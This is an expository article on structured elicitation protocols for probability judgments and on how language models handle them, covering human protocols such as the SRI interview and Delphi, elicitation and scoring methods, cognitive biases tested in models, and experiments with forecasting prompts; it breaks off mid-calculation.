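# Structured elicitation protocols for probability judgments from language models

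## What is a structured elicitation protocol, and what is it compared with?

A structured elicitation protocol is a fixed sequence of steps for getting probability judgments from an expert. Decision analysts and statisticians use these protocols when a decision depends on a number that nobody has measured, such as the sales of a product not yet on the market or the long-term survival of patients on a new therapy. The result is either a probability for an event or a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity. In most protocols, the expert agrees on an exact question and reviews the evidence before giving any number, and most also include a later check of the answers.

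Large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, will give a probability for almost any event when asked. Researchers have therefore begun to put models through the same steps. To test whether the steps help, researchers compare the probabilities a model gives after a protocol, or after a single step of one, with those it gives when simply asked.

### Why analysts do not simply ask for a number

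An expert can nearly always give a number, but the wording and order of the questions affect it. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes an exercise from ten training courses in which participants judged how many Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales. Participants were randomly assigned to one of two question orders. About 90 first gave the probability that the count exceeded 8 million, then the probability that it exceeded 2 million, and about 90 others answered in the reverse order. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions. The 8 million figure acted as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little.

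Asking for a range can also go wrong, because people may make it too narrow. In some studies that asked for intervals with a 95% chance of containing the true value, as few as 65% of the intervals contained it. One possible reason is that people take "95%" to mean only "very likely". When O'Hagan asked a class how long to allow for a taxi ride to Heathrow, some gave a 95% upper bound first and others a bound they were "almost sure" of. The average answer in both groups was about 90 minutes.

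### The five stages of the Stanford protocol

In the 1970s, the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed an interview that many later protocols build on. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) divides the interview into five stages and illustrates it with a disguised version of a real session, in which an analyst questions a marketing man about yearly sales of a planned machine.

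The first stage, motivating, guards against experts shading their answers for their own reasons. The interviewer explains what the probabilities are for and asks openly who stands to gain or lose by them. Smallcastle spent four years as a salesman beating his own estimates by 400%, and he sees lowballing as the right strategy. He also badly wants the project to go ahead. The interviewer replies that the analysis is meant to decide whether to do the project at all, and that a low estimate could make it look not worth doing. The manual also advises interviewers to point out at this stage that a distribution, unlike a sales target, is not a commitment.

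The next stage, structuring, is meant to ensure that the interviewer and the expert are talking about the same quantity. The quantity's definition has to pass the clairvoyant test, meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to state the value without asking for clarification. "Sales of THETA" fails because it doesn't specify the year or the markets, so the two settle on domestic sales in a year when the product has matured, about four years on. If the expert would find it easier to judge parts of a quantity separately, the interviewer splits it up at this stage.

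In the conditioning stage, the interviewer draws out what the expert knows so that the judgment does not rest on whichever fact came to mind first. Asked how sales of comparable products had compared with early forecasts, Smallcastle recalls results ranging from a tenth of the forecast to four times the forecast. His own figure for THETA, 1,000 units, is also the number in the company's plans, which makes it a likely anchor. To counter this, the interviewer asks him to imagine that sales have already reached an extreme 2,000 units and to explain how that happened. His explanations show that he had been considering only the accounting market. Once he includes other uses, the figure he would be surprised to see exceeded rises to about 3,000.

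Only now, in the encoding stage, does the interviewer turn the judgment into numbers, and even then mostly without asking for any. The preferred tool is a probability wheel, a spinning disk with an orange and a blue sector. Which is more likely, that the pointer stops on orange or that sales stay below a given value? The interviewer changes the size of the orange sector until the expert cannot choose, and the orange share is then the probability. This goes on for five to ten values in no obvious order, beginning away from the most likely one so as not to plant an anchor. The interviewer plots the answers out of the expert's sight, because people who see a curve forming tend to bend their later answers to fit it. (The wheel fixes the values and asks for probabilities, as fixed-interval methods do; variable-interval methods fix the probabilities and ask for the values.)

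In verifying, the interviewer tests whether the expert believes the resulting curve. The example curve for THETA puts the probability of sales not exceeding 1,400 at 0.65, so the interviewer sets the wheel to 65% orange and offers the expert the same prize for a bet on either orange or sales of at most 1,400. If the expert has no preference between the bets, that confirms the point on the curve. The interviewer should also check the curve's shape. In another example, about the number of tanks a country will have in use in five years, the curve makes a middling number less likely than either a low or a high one. The interviewer has to ask why, because this could be a mistake, or the expert may think the total depends on whether the tank works only in deserts or in the tropics too.

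A session takes 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of cases the stages before encoding take longer than the encoding. Stael von Holstein and Matheson found that questionnaires usually lead to serious biases when no interviewer is present, and that interviews by computer almost always produce distributions that are too narrow. A prompt sent to a language model looks much more like a questionnaire than an interview.

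In probability theory, conditioning on evidence means replacing the probability of an event with its probability given that evidence, which is what Bayes' rule computes. The SRI manual uses "conditioning" more broadly, for a mostly informal stage that brings the relevant evidence to mind before the expert commits to a number. It includes formal revision only for "rare situations" in which the quantity is important and the problem clearly structured. In those situations, the interviewer encodes the expert's distribution before the new evidence and the probability of that evidence under each possible value, then combines the two arithmetically. *Belief Assessment*, an article in *Management Science*, supports the broader meaning. It treats forming a belief as a separate process from putting a probability on it. Forming a belief, in its account, involves reasoning as well as judgment, and analysts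 had developed few procedures for it.

### Protocols for more than one expert

The SRI interview involves one expert, while four other protocols are for groups and differ mainly in how much the experts may influence each other. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares all four for use in health care.

SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, relies on discussion. Experts work from a shared dossier of evidence and write down their judgments privately, starting with the lowest and highest plausible values. A facilitator then reveals the judgments and leads a debate about the differences. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer of the debate would hold.

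In the Delphi method, experts work separately. Each gives an estimate, receives an anonymous summary of the others' estimates, and may revise over two or more rounds. The classic version collects single estimates, but the European Food Safety Authority adapted it to collect probability distributions, which it averages after a fixed number of rounds.

IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", falls between these two. Experts make private estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and then make a second, final private estimate. A formula combines the final estimates, so the experts don't have to reach agreement.

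Cooke's classical method requires no interaction among the experts. In addition to the target questions, they answer seed questions, to which the analyst already knows the answers. Experts whose intervals on the seed questions are both accurate and narrow enough to be informative get more weight in the final average.

How much these protocols improve human judgment is less certain than their long manuals suggest. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, know of no well-powered experiment that compares the protocols. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, reviewed the existing guidelines and found that almost none of the recommended choices had empirical support. O'Hagan explains that a proper trial would be hard to run because it would need many genuine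 experts, randomly assigned to protocols, judging many quantities whose true values later become known. The closest existing test supports Cooke's weights over equal ones, but it scores the experts on seed questions rather than on the quantities of interest.

### How to ask a language model

With a language model, a researcher must first choose how to obtain a probability, because there are several methods and they can give different results.

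The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to have it write one down, which is called its stated probability. In *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), the model writes an answer and a confidence score in the same reply. This format is easy to read but lets the model fix on the answer it already prefers. Stated probabilities are also coarse. Xiong and colleagues (2024), as summarized in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), found that models' confidence in their own answers falls mostly between 80 and 100% and mostly on multiples of 5.

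A researcher can also ask the same question repeatedly. Replies can differ because a model generates its words partly at random, so if 14 of 20 replies say that an event will happen, 0.7 can serve as the probability. Alternatively, the researcher can average the probabilities stated in the replies. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that sampling methods take 4 to 6.8 times as much computation as having the model give only its answer.

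The remaining way uses the model's internal probabilities instead of a number it writes. A model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, and it computes a probability for every candidate token before picking one. For a longer answer, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of the token "True". Both methods are awkward for models that reason before they answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the probability of the first token does not measure the answer such a model eventually reaches.

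No method is clearly best. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), one earlier study found stated probabilities better calibrated than sampled ones, another found token probabilities better on less common questions, and a third found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The paper itself found that the ranking of methods can change with the measure used, even when the answers are identical.

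Direct prompting, the baseline for every protocol step, means asking a model for a probability in one plain request and taking the number it writes. Some versions allow only a number, while others let the model reason first, and a step that improves on the first kind may add nothing to the second. A protocol that calls the model five times should beat the average of five direct answers, since otherwise its gain over a single answer may come from the repetition.

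### How to tell whether a probability was good

| Measure | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | The mean of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not; lower is better | A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen | Of 100 events given 70%, about 70 happen |
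| Coverage | The share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals | If 30 of 50 intervals meant to be 90% sure contain the true value, coverage is 60% and the intervals are too narrow |
| Coherence | Agreement of a set of probabilities with the rules of probability | Rain at 0.3 and no rain at 0.7 is coherent; 0.3 and 0.8 is not |
| Log-odds | ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up | 0.5 is 0 and 0.8 is 1.39; evidence four times as probable if the event happens as if it does not adds ln 4 = 1.39, and so moves 0.5 to 0.8 |

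Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Suppose that it rains on 10 of 100 days, and that a forecaster gives rain 0.9 and dry weather 0.1 every morning. The forecasts are coherent because the two numbers always add up to 1, but their Brier score is 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by giving 0.5 every time. Checking coherence can reveal that at least one probability is wrong before the outcome is known, but it can't detect errors that leave the probabilities consistent with each other.

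A study that reports only better calibration has not shown better forecasts, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If half of all events happen, a forecaster who always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another who gives 0.9 to half the events and 0.1 to the rest is just as well calibrated if 90% of the first group and 10% of the second happen, but has a better (lower) Brier score of 0.09.

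### Why results for people may not hold for models

Some steps of a human protocol exist because of limits that a model does not share. The SRI interviewer hides the plotted curve because the expert remembers earlier answers and could anchor on them. A researcher can remove this source of anchoring for a model by asking each question in a fresh session, where the model has no memory of the others, though any anchor inside the question remains. Human experts also tire, and Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions in a day is a reasonable load. A model can answer thousands without tiring.

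A model has no sales quota to motivate it, but training can distort its answers in a comparable way. Kalai and colleagues (2025), also summarized in *Hearsay or Fact?*, argue that marking answers only right or wrong rewards a model for guessing over admitting doubt. A friendly explanation of what the numbers are for may help with Smallcastle, but it would not obviously correct this distortion in a model.

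Many current models also reason step by step before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. An instruction to consider the evidence first may therefore be redundant, so gains from such instructions in older models are weak evidence of similar gains in newer ones.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, nonetheless recommends that models standing in for experts go through a structured process like the one used with people. That is a sensible default, but it assumes that the steps work on models, which needs to be tested. Such tests are feasible. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses models as the panelists, notes that these panels are inexpensive and reproducible, which removes much of the practical obstacle that O'Hagan saw to trials with people.

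### How well models forecast in late 2026

The baseline is already strong. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots, which are models plus the instructions and software their builders added. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935), compared with 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that on its own benchmark the best models probably now match people with exceptional forecasting records. Bots below the top vary widely in skill, however, and a team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison trailed the professionals by 12.08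 points per question.

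## Which human judgment biases reappear in language models?

A protocol step that counters a human bias may do nothing for a model that lacks that bias. Researchers have tested models for five biases. The conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect have largely disappeared in the strongest models, at least when the problem is stated plainly. Anchoring persists, mainly on questions that the model cannot answer from memory. Hindsight and default effects are small or inconsistent, and in hindsight tests some models err in the opposite direction from people.

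Most studies look at one bias at a time. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested all five on the same models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting, and the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Jhang preregistered the hypotheses, statistical tests and smallest effects of interest, publishing them before collecting the main data. The smallest effect of interest was 5 percentage points for most probabilities. Jhang asked every question in a fresh session and in two formats. One asked for a single number, and the other asked for five estimates with weights, which Jhang averaged.

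### Anchoring

O'Hagan's census exercise, with its figure of 8 million, is one demonstration of anchoring. The best-known one comes from Tversky and Kahneman in 1974. A wheel landed on 10 or 65, and participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was larger or smaller than that number. They then gave their own estimates, which were higher among those who had seen 65. Psychologists measure the size of the pull with an anchoring index:

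index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models for anchoring on 100 new questions. Sixty asked for a comparison with a number and then for an estimate, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. The other 40 began with an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. After 100 runs per condition, the researchers counted a question as anchored if the shift in answers was both statistically significant and large (for the two-step questions,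 an index above 0.4). The two reasoning models anchored least often, on 22% and 25% of questions, followed by GPT-4o at 27%. The smallest model anchored most often, at 61%.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded that stronger models were consistently biased by hints. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions from a forecasting game with either a low or a high hint, such as another player's guess that it would be 60°F or 76°F in Ottawa on Sunday. Of 162 differences between high-hint and low-hint answers, 151 followed the direction of the hints. Telling the models to ignore the hint or to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Lou and Sun recommend giving the model hints from several angles so that no single one dominates.

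Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. In Lou and Sun's study, GPT-4 and GPT-4o often gave the same number in all 30 runs of a question, so even a small shift counted as consistent, whereas Huang and colleagues required a large shift. On Lou and Sun's first question, hints 600 apart moved GPT-4's average answer by 123, GPT-4o's by 317 and that of GPT-3.5, the weakest model, by 399. Lou and Sun also tested no reasoning models, and some of their hints were useful. For example, another player's guess is weak evidence about the weather, so a good forecaster might reasonably move a little toward it.

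Anchoring in language models depends heavily on what the model already knows. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, its index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning it nearly repeated the anchor. People, at about 0.49, tend to fall in between because they anchor even when they have some relevant knowledge. Owusu and Feldman (2026), as summarized in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), found that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while unconfident models shift toward it even when they are accurate.

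Repeating an anchor about an invented quantity is not clearly a bias, since the anchor is the only number available. Jhang ran a cleaner test, using anchors equal to the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. The prompt described each anchor as either the output of a random number generator or a figure from a reliable source. A random number carries no information, yet Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95 for random anchors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 were barely affected, and gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.04, which is consistent with its score of 0 on general knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini already answered so many questions correctly that Jhang dropped the anchoring tests planned for them.

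Forecasting questions are more like the invented quantities than like general knowledge, because nobody knows the answers yet. The SRI interviewer takes care not to suggest a number, and the same care is therefore still sensible when writing a prompt, even for a strong model.

### The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is judging two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. P(A and B) can never exceed P(B), because B happens whenever A and B both happen. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1983 test, participants read a description of Linda that fit the stereotype of a feminist. They rated it more probable that she was a feminist and a bank teller than that she was a bank teller.

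Early language models made this error too. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for a more general pattern behind such errors. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, half concerning English weather in 2025 and half concerning politics and society. They then combined the answers into eight sums, each of which equals zero if the probabilities are coherent. Two of them are:

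P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

When people supply the probabilities, sums with as many added as subtracted terms come out near zero on average. Sums with one extra added term come out too high, and those with two extra are too high by about twice as much. All four models showed the same pattern, although the larger model in each family deviated less. The models' answers to a repeated question also varied most for events with probabilities near 0.5, as people's do.

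Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian sampler, a theory of human judgment. It assumes that people have coherent underlying probabilities but can only sample from them. To judge an event, a person imagines the situation N times, counts the x times in which the event happens, and blends the result with a prior belief centered on 0.5. The answer is (x + β)/(N + 2β), where β is the strength of the prior. For an event with underlying probability θ, the average answer is then:

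N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this comes to 0.8θ + 0.1, so 0.1 is added to every answer. These additions cancel in the first sum above, but in the second, two are added and one is subtracted, which leaves the sum at 0.1. The same pull toward 0.5 can produce a conjunction fallacy if people draw fewer samples for complicated events. Suppose θ is 0.10 for B and 0.08 for A and B together, and a person draws eight samples for B but only four for the pair. The average answers are then 0.18 for B and 0.22 for the pair.

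It is far from certain that models do this. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits the sums equally well. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler partly because other researchers had described next-word prediction as implicit Bayesian inference. They also note that answering 0.5 to every question would produce similar deviations. The safest reading is that the models' answers were pulled toward 0.5, though the cause is unclear.

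GPT-5 is far more coherent than people on the same kind of question. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked it to judge the chances that Trump or Biden would win particular states and combinations of states, a task Americans had done shortly before the 2020 election. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions for each of 553 participants, taking on the person's age, gender, education and home state.

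| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" judgments that broke the conjunction rule | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these violations in which "A and B" exceeded both A and B | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" judgments that fell below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 1 of the two candidates' chances in a state, added together | 0.248 | 0.00004 |

The set-up may explain why GPT-5 followed the last rule almost perfectly but not the others. To imitate human memory, the researchers gave the model only its seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5 still had its answer for Trump in Ohio when it gave one for Biden. By the time it reached combinations of states, it no longer had most of those answers. The researchers also asked for first impressions, so a model allowed to reason and given its earlier answers might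 make fewer errors. GPT-5 had information about who won the election, but it did not simply repeat the result. It gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which he lost.

Jhang wrote new character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends watching birds, and asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. In Sonnet 5.5 and in Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high setting, the average probability of the combination was lower than that of its less likely part, consistent with the rule that a combination can't be more likely than either of its parts. Asking for all the related probabilities in one prompt, which shows how they fit together, lowered the combination relative to its less likely part by a further 2.3 to 3.4 points in four of the six configurations.

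### Base-rate neglect

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. Psychologists often test for it by telling people how common a medical condition is and how accurate a test for it is, then asking how likely someone who tests positive is to have the condition. People often answer with a number near the test's hit rate, although they do better when given counts of people instead of percentages.

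One of Jhang's problems has a base rate of 10%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 people, 100 have the condition, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 900 without it, another 90 test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 50% probability of having the condition. On the log-odds scale, the base rate of 10% is −2.20. A positive result is nine times as probable with the condition as without it, which adds ln 9 = 2.20 for a total of 0, or 50%.

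Jhang repeated each problem with base rates of 1% and 30%, for which the correct answers are 8.3% and 79.4%. Someone who ignored the base rate would give the same answer all three times. The models adjusted their answers almost exactly as they should. In the trial phase, all six configurations showed hardly any bias to reduce, so Jhang dropped the planned base-rate tests.

Large errors return when the numbers are embedded in a story and the model does not reason before answering. In a smaller follow-up with eight stories, four models with reasoning switched off missed the correct answer by an average of 11 to 26 points when asked for a single estimate. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-120b had an average error below 0.1 points. Qwen3-8B often seemed to copy a number from the story. When it answered on a scale from 0 to 100, 14 of its 32 answers matched one of the story's three percentages. This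 looks much like the human habit of repeating the hit rate. Real forecasting questions seldom state a base rate and a hit rate together, so the stories are probably the better guide to what a weaker model will do.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by telling some participants the outcome of an event and asking how likely it would have seemed without that knowledge. The bias matters for testing models because researchers often use past events whose outcomes may be in the training data. Jhang cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found limits to how well models can act as if they did not know such outcomes.

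In Jhang's experiment, the models read 90 short everyday situations and estimated the probability of two possible outcomes of each. In other sessions, the prompt revealed that one of the outcomes had happened and asked what the model would have predicted from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would raise these estimates. When the prompt also told the model to set the outcome aside, four configurations gave lower estimates on average than they had without knowing the outcome. Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates fell by an average of 1.9 points at the low reasoning setting and 4.0 at the high one.

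The instruction seems to be part of the reason, since without it the estimates were 3.9 points higher in Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher in Gemini at the high setting. The models may be overcorrecting, but Jhang did not identify the cause. The models may also have seen the situations in training, because they come from a public dataset. Other researchers have found that models shift in the same direction as people. In a 2026 study of clinical timelines by Matsuura and colleagues, also cited by Jhang, knowledge of later events changed models' judgments in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

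### Status quo and default effects

People tend to stay with what they already have and to accept whatever is preselected. In a 1988 study by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, participants chose an option more often when the question presented it as the status quo. Jhang's review of earlier work on language models describes one study in which models preferred change on average and another in which they preferred the status quo.

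Jhang suspected that earlier prompts had combined different cues. For example, a prefilled option can look like a recommendation, and following a recommendation is not a bias. In the new experiment, models estimated how likely a given option was to be better for the person deciding in each of 32 everyday decisions. Some prompts labeled an option as the current one or the default and stated that the label was random. Others said that an independent adviser had recommended it. None of the tests confirmed an effect of the random labels, and several of the average effects were small. Advice moved the probabilities by more than 5 points in every configuration, which is reasonable because an adviser's opinion carries information.

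These questions asked for probabilities, but models may behave differently when they have to choose. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared models on ten questions about beliefs and six about preferences. Newer and larger models were more rational on the belief questions but more like people on the preference questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the belief questions right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one preference question, and Claude 3 Opus did so on four. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the results suggest that some biases may shrink as models improve while others grow.

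### Errors that come from asking for several estimates

Averaging several estimates from the same person can improve accuracy, a finding known as "the crowd within". Jhang's second format applies a similar idea to models, but all five estimates come from one reply. When asked about Tomasz in this format, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the direct answer of 2%.

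Half of Jhang's 20 hypotheses concerned how this format changes the biases. Screening removed many of the planned tests, leaving 45 across five configurations. Qwen3-8B served only as a point of comparison. The results confirmed the predicted direction in 11 of the 45 tests, and only one effect was clearly larger than the smallest effect of interest.

That effect was harmful and came from prompts that told the model a result had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points. This may be partly because no estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among the five pulls their average down. The format does not always increase error, since Sonnet 5.5's fell by 4.2 points on the same questions.

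Jhang ran a second preregistered study to test whether the extra estimates or the weights caused the trouble. Four other setups of smaller or open models answered base-rate and framing problems. A framing problem gives either the success rates of two groups or the equivalent failure rates, and the answer should be the same either way. The figures below are average errors in percentage points, and the framing gap is the difference between answers to the two versions.

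| Format | Base-rate error | Framing error | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. When Jhang averaged the estimates from the replies that included weights equally instead, the errors changed by less than 0.1 points, so the request for weights apparently led the models to produce worse estimates. This effect has no obvious counterpart in the human research. On framing problems, several estimates still beat a direct answer, but most of that gain came from one model, Gemma 4 26B.

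Jhang also tried to stop models from copying numbers from the story by having them answer on a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15. Exact copies of the story's percentages fell from 31% of replies to under 2%, but the average error rose by about 7 points, so removing a symptom of bias does not necessarily make answers more accurate.

The results in the table clearly support having the model do the arithmetic when a problem has a computable answer. Forecasts have no such answer, so it is still unclear whether extra estimates improve them.

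### Broad batteries and famous questions

Some researchers test many biases at once. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests 20 models for 30 biases. Its anchoring test compares a model's estimate of a quantity with the estimate it gives after first judging whether the quantity is above or below a stated value. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using 220 newly written scenarios. The models gave biased answers 17.8% to 57.3% of the time, and larger models generally gave fewer.

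Such totals need care, because a "biased" answer is not always a mistake. In one of Knipper and colleagues' illustrations, an electrician and a therapist are together, one in overalls and the other in dress clothes. The researchers count it as a bias to assume the well-dressed one is the therapist, but clothes are evidence about a person's job. In another illustration, they count it as a bias to prefer a sure 100 coins to a gamble worth 150 on average, though many careful people would choose the sure coins.

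*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) found that a neutral message earlier in the conversation changed the measured bias in all eight models tested and increased it in seven, although anchoring hardly changed. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), warnings meant to reduce bias made three older models slightly worse on judgment questions. Both studies drew their judgment scenarios from the 30-bias battery, so their results are not fully independent of it.

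*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) created 2,430 versions of an anchoring test by varying the model (nine were used), the wording, the distance of the anchors and other details. Different versions led to different conclusions. A researcher who tried several and reported only one could therefore show either anchoring or its absence, which is a good reason to give extra weight to preregistered work such as Jhang's.

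Models may also have read about the famous experiments and memorized the right answer to the Linda problem, or the typical human one. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) therefore tested six small models on the original question about African countries but based the totals only on similar questions about other groups of countries. Most of the estimates still moved toward the anchor. Recognizing a test may not protect a model anyway, since naming the anchoring effect in the prompt did not reduce it in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. Familiar wording can even increase errors. Jhang cites a study by Chadimová and colleagues in which models made fewer errors on a modified Linda problem once meaningless codes replaced the words that trigger the stereotype.

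New questions solve part of this problem. Huang, Bie and colleagues had a model draft their anchoring questions and checked that the tested models did not already know the answers. But once such questions are published, they can end up in the training data of later models. New wording also leaves the form recognizable. For example, a sketch of a birdwatching truck driver is still plainly a Linda problem. The election questions put to GPT-5 look more like ordinary forecasting, but their outcomes were already known. Questions about future events avoid both difficulties.

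## Do good forecasters' habits, written into a prompt, beat asking directly?

Prompts based on good forecasters' habits mostly do not beat asking directly. Telling a model to start from base rates may improve its forecasts slightly, but the evidence is weak, and telling it to reason in a Bayesian way has made forecasts worse in several tests. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough of these tests in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. Two of the researchers, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, are known for their work on superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records whose habits inspired several of the prompts. The team tested models from 2024, but less systematic studies of 2025 and 2026 models mostly agree with its results.

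### 37 instructions against a plain request

In the first of two studies, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. The models' training data did not cover any of the events. The questions included whether Ukraine would regain control over Crimea before the end of 2024 and whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on December 15 than on December 8.

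Each model answered every question with each of 38 prompts. The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100% in a fixed format, and the other 37 added or changed an instruction. The table lists the instructions closest to the steps of a human protocol. The changes in Brier score come from the preregistered main analysis, and a negative change is an improvement.

| Prompt | Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50%, in points |
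|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Give a probability | – | 13.4 |
| Frequency-based reasoning | Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, then forecast | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust for this case | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Premortem | Imagine that the event has happened and explain how, then do the same for its not happening | −0.008 | 15.4 |
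| Event decomposition | Estimate the probability of each key event or factor, then combine them | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| Fermi estimate | Estimate the main components from general knowledge, then combine them | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior probability and update it after each new piece of information | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | Write five candidate answers with reasons, assess each, and select the most promising | +0.033 | 17.5 |

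Only the two largest changes, both harmful, were statistically significant in this analysis. The others were small but would matter if real. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.227 for Llama, so an improvement of 0.014 would be about three-quarters of the gap between the best and worst models.

The premortem prompt resembles the step in the SRI interview where Smallcastle has to explain how sales reached 2,000 units. Both decomposition prompts require the whole calculation in one reply, which is a weaker test of decomposition than asking about each part separately.

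Warnings about bias did not help either. Cautioning the models about anchoring changed the score by 0.001, and cautioning them about overconfidence did not change it. The score was 0.011 worse with a warning against round numbers. Calling the model a highly accurate superforecaster improved the score by only 0.001. Another prompt offered a $100 tip for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100%, shrinking to nothing at 50%. This encourages overconfidence, but the score worsened by only 0.006.

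### Are the base-rate gains real?

Schoenegger and colleagues also preregistered a simpler analysis, in which the two base-rate prompts do look helpful. For each question and model, they subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from the other prompt's score, then used a t-test to check whether the average difference was significantly different from zero. The frequency prompt improved the score by an average of 0.019 and the base-rate prompt by 0.016. Asking the model to name a general principle first improved it by 0.015. All three gains remained significant after a correction for the number of prompts tested.

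The correction is necessary because 37 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms even if no prompt had any effect. The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and, in essence, multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the prompt did nothing.) In the main analysis, the frequency prompt's p-value was about 0.0104, the third smallest:

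0.0104 × 37/3 = 0.128

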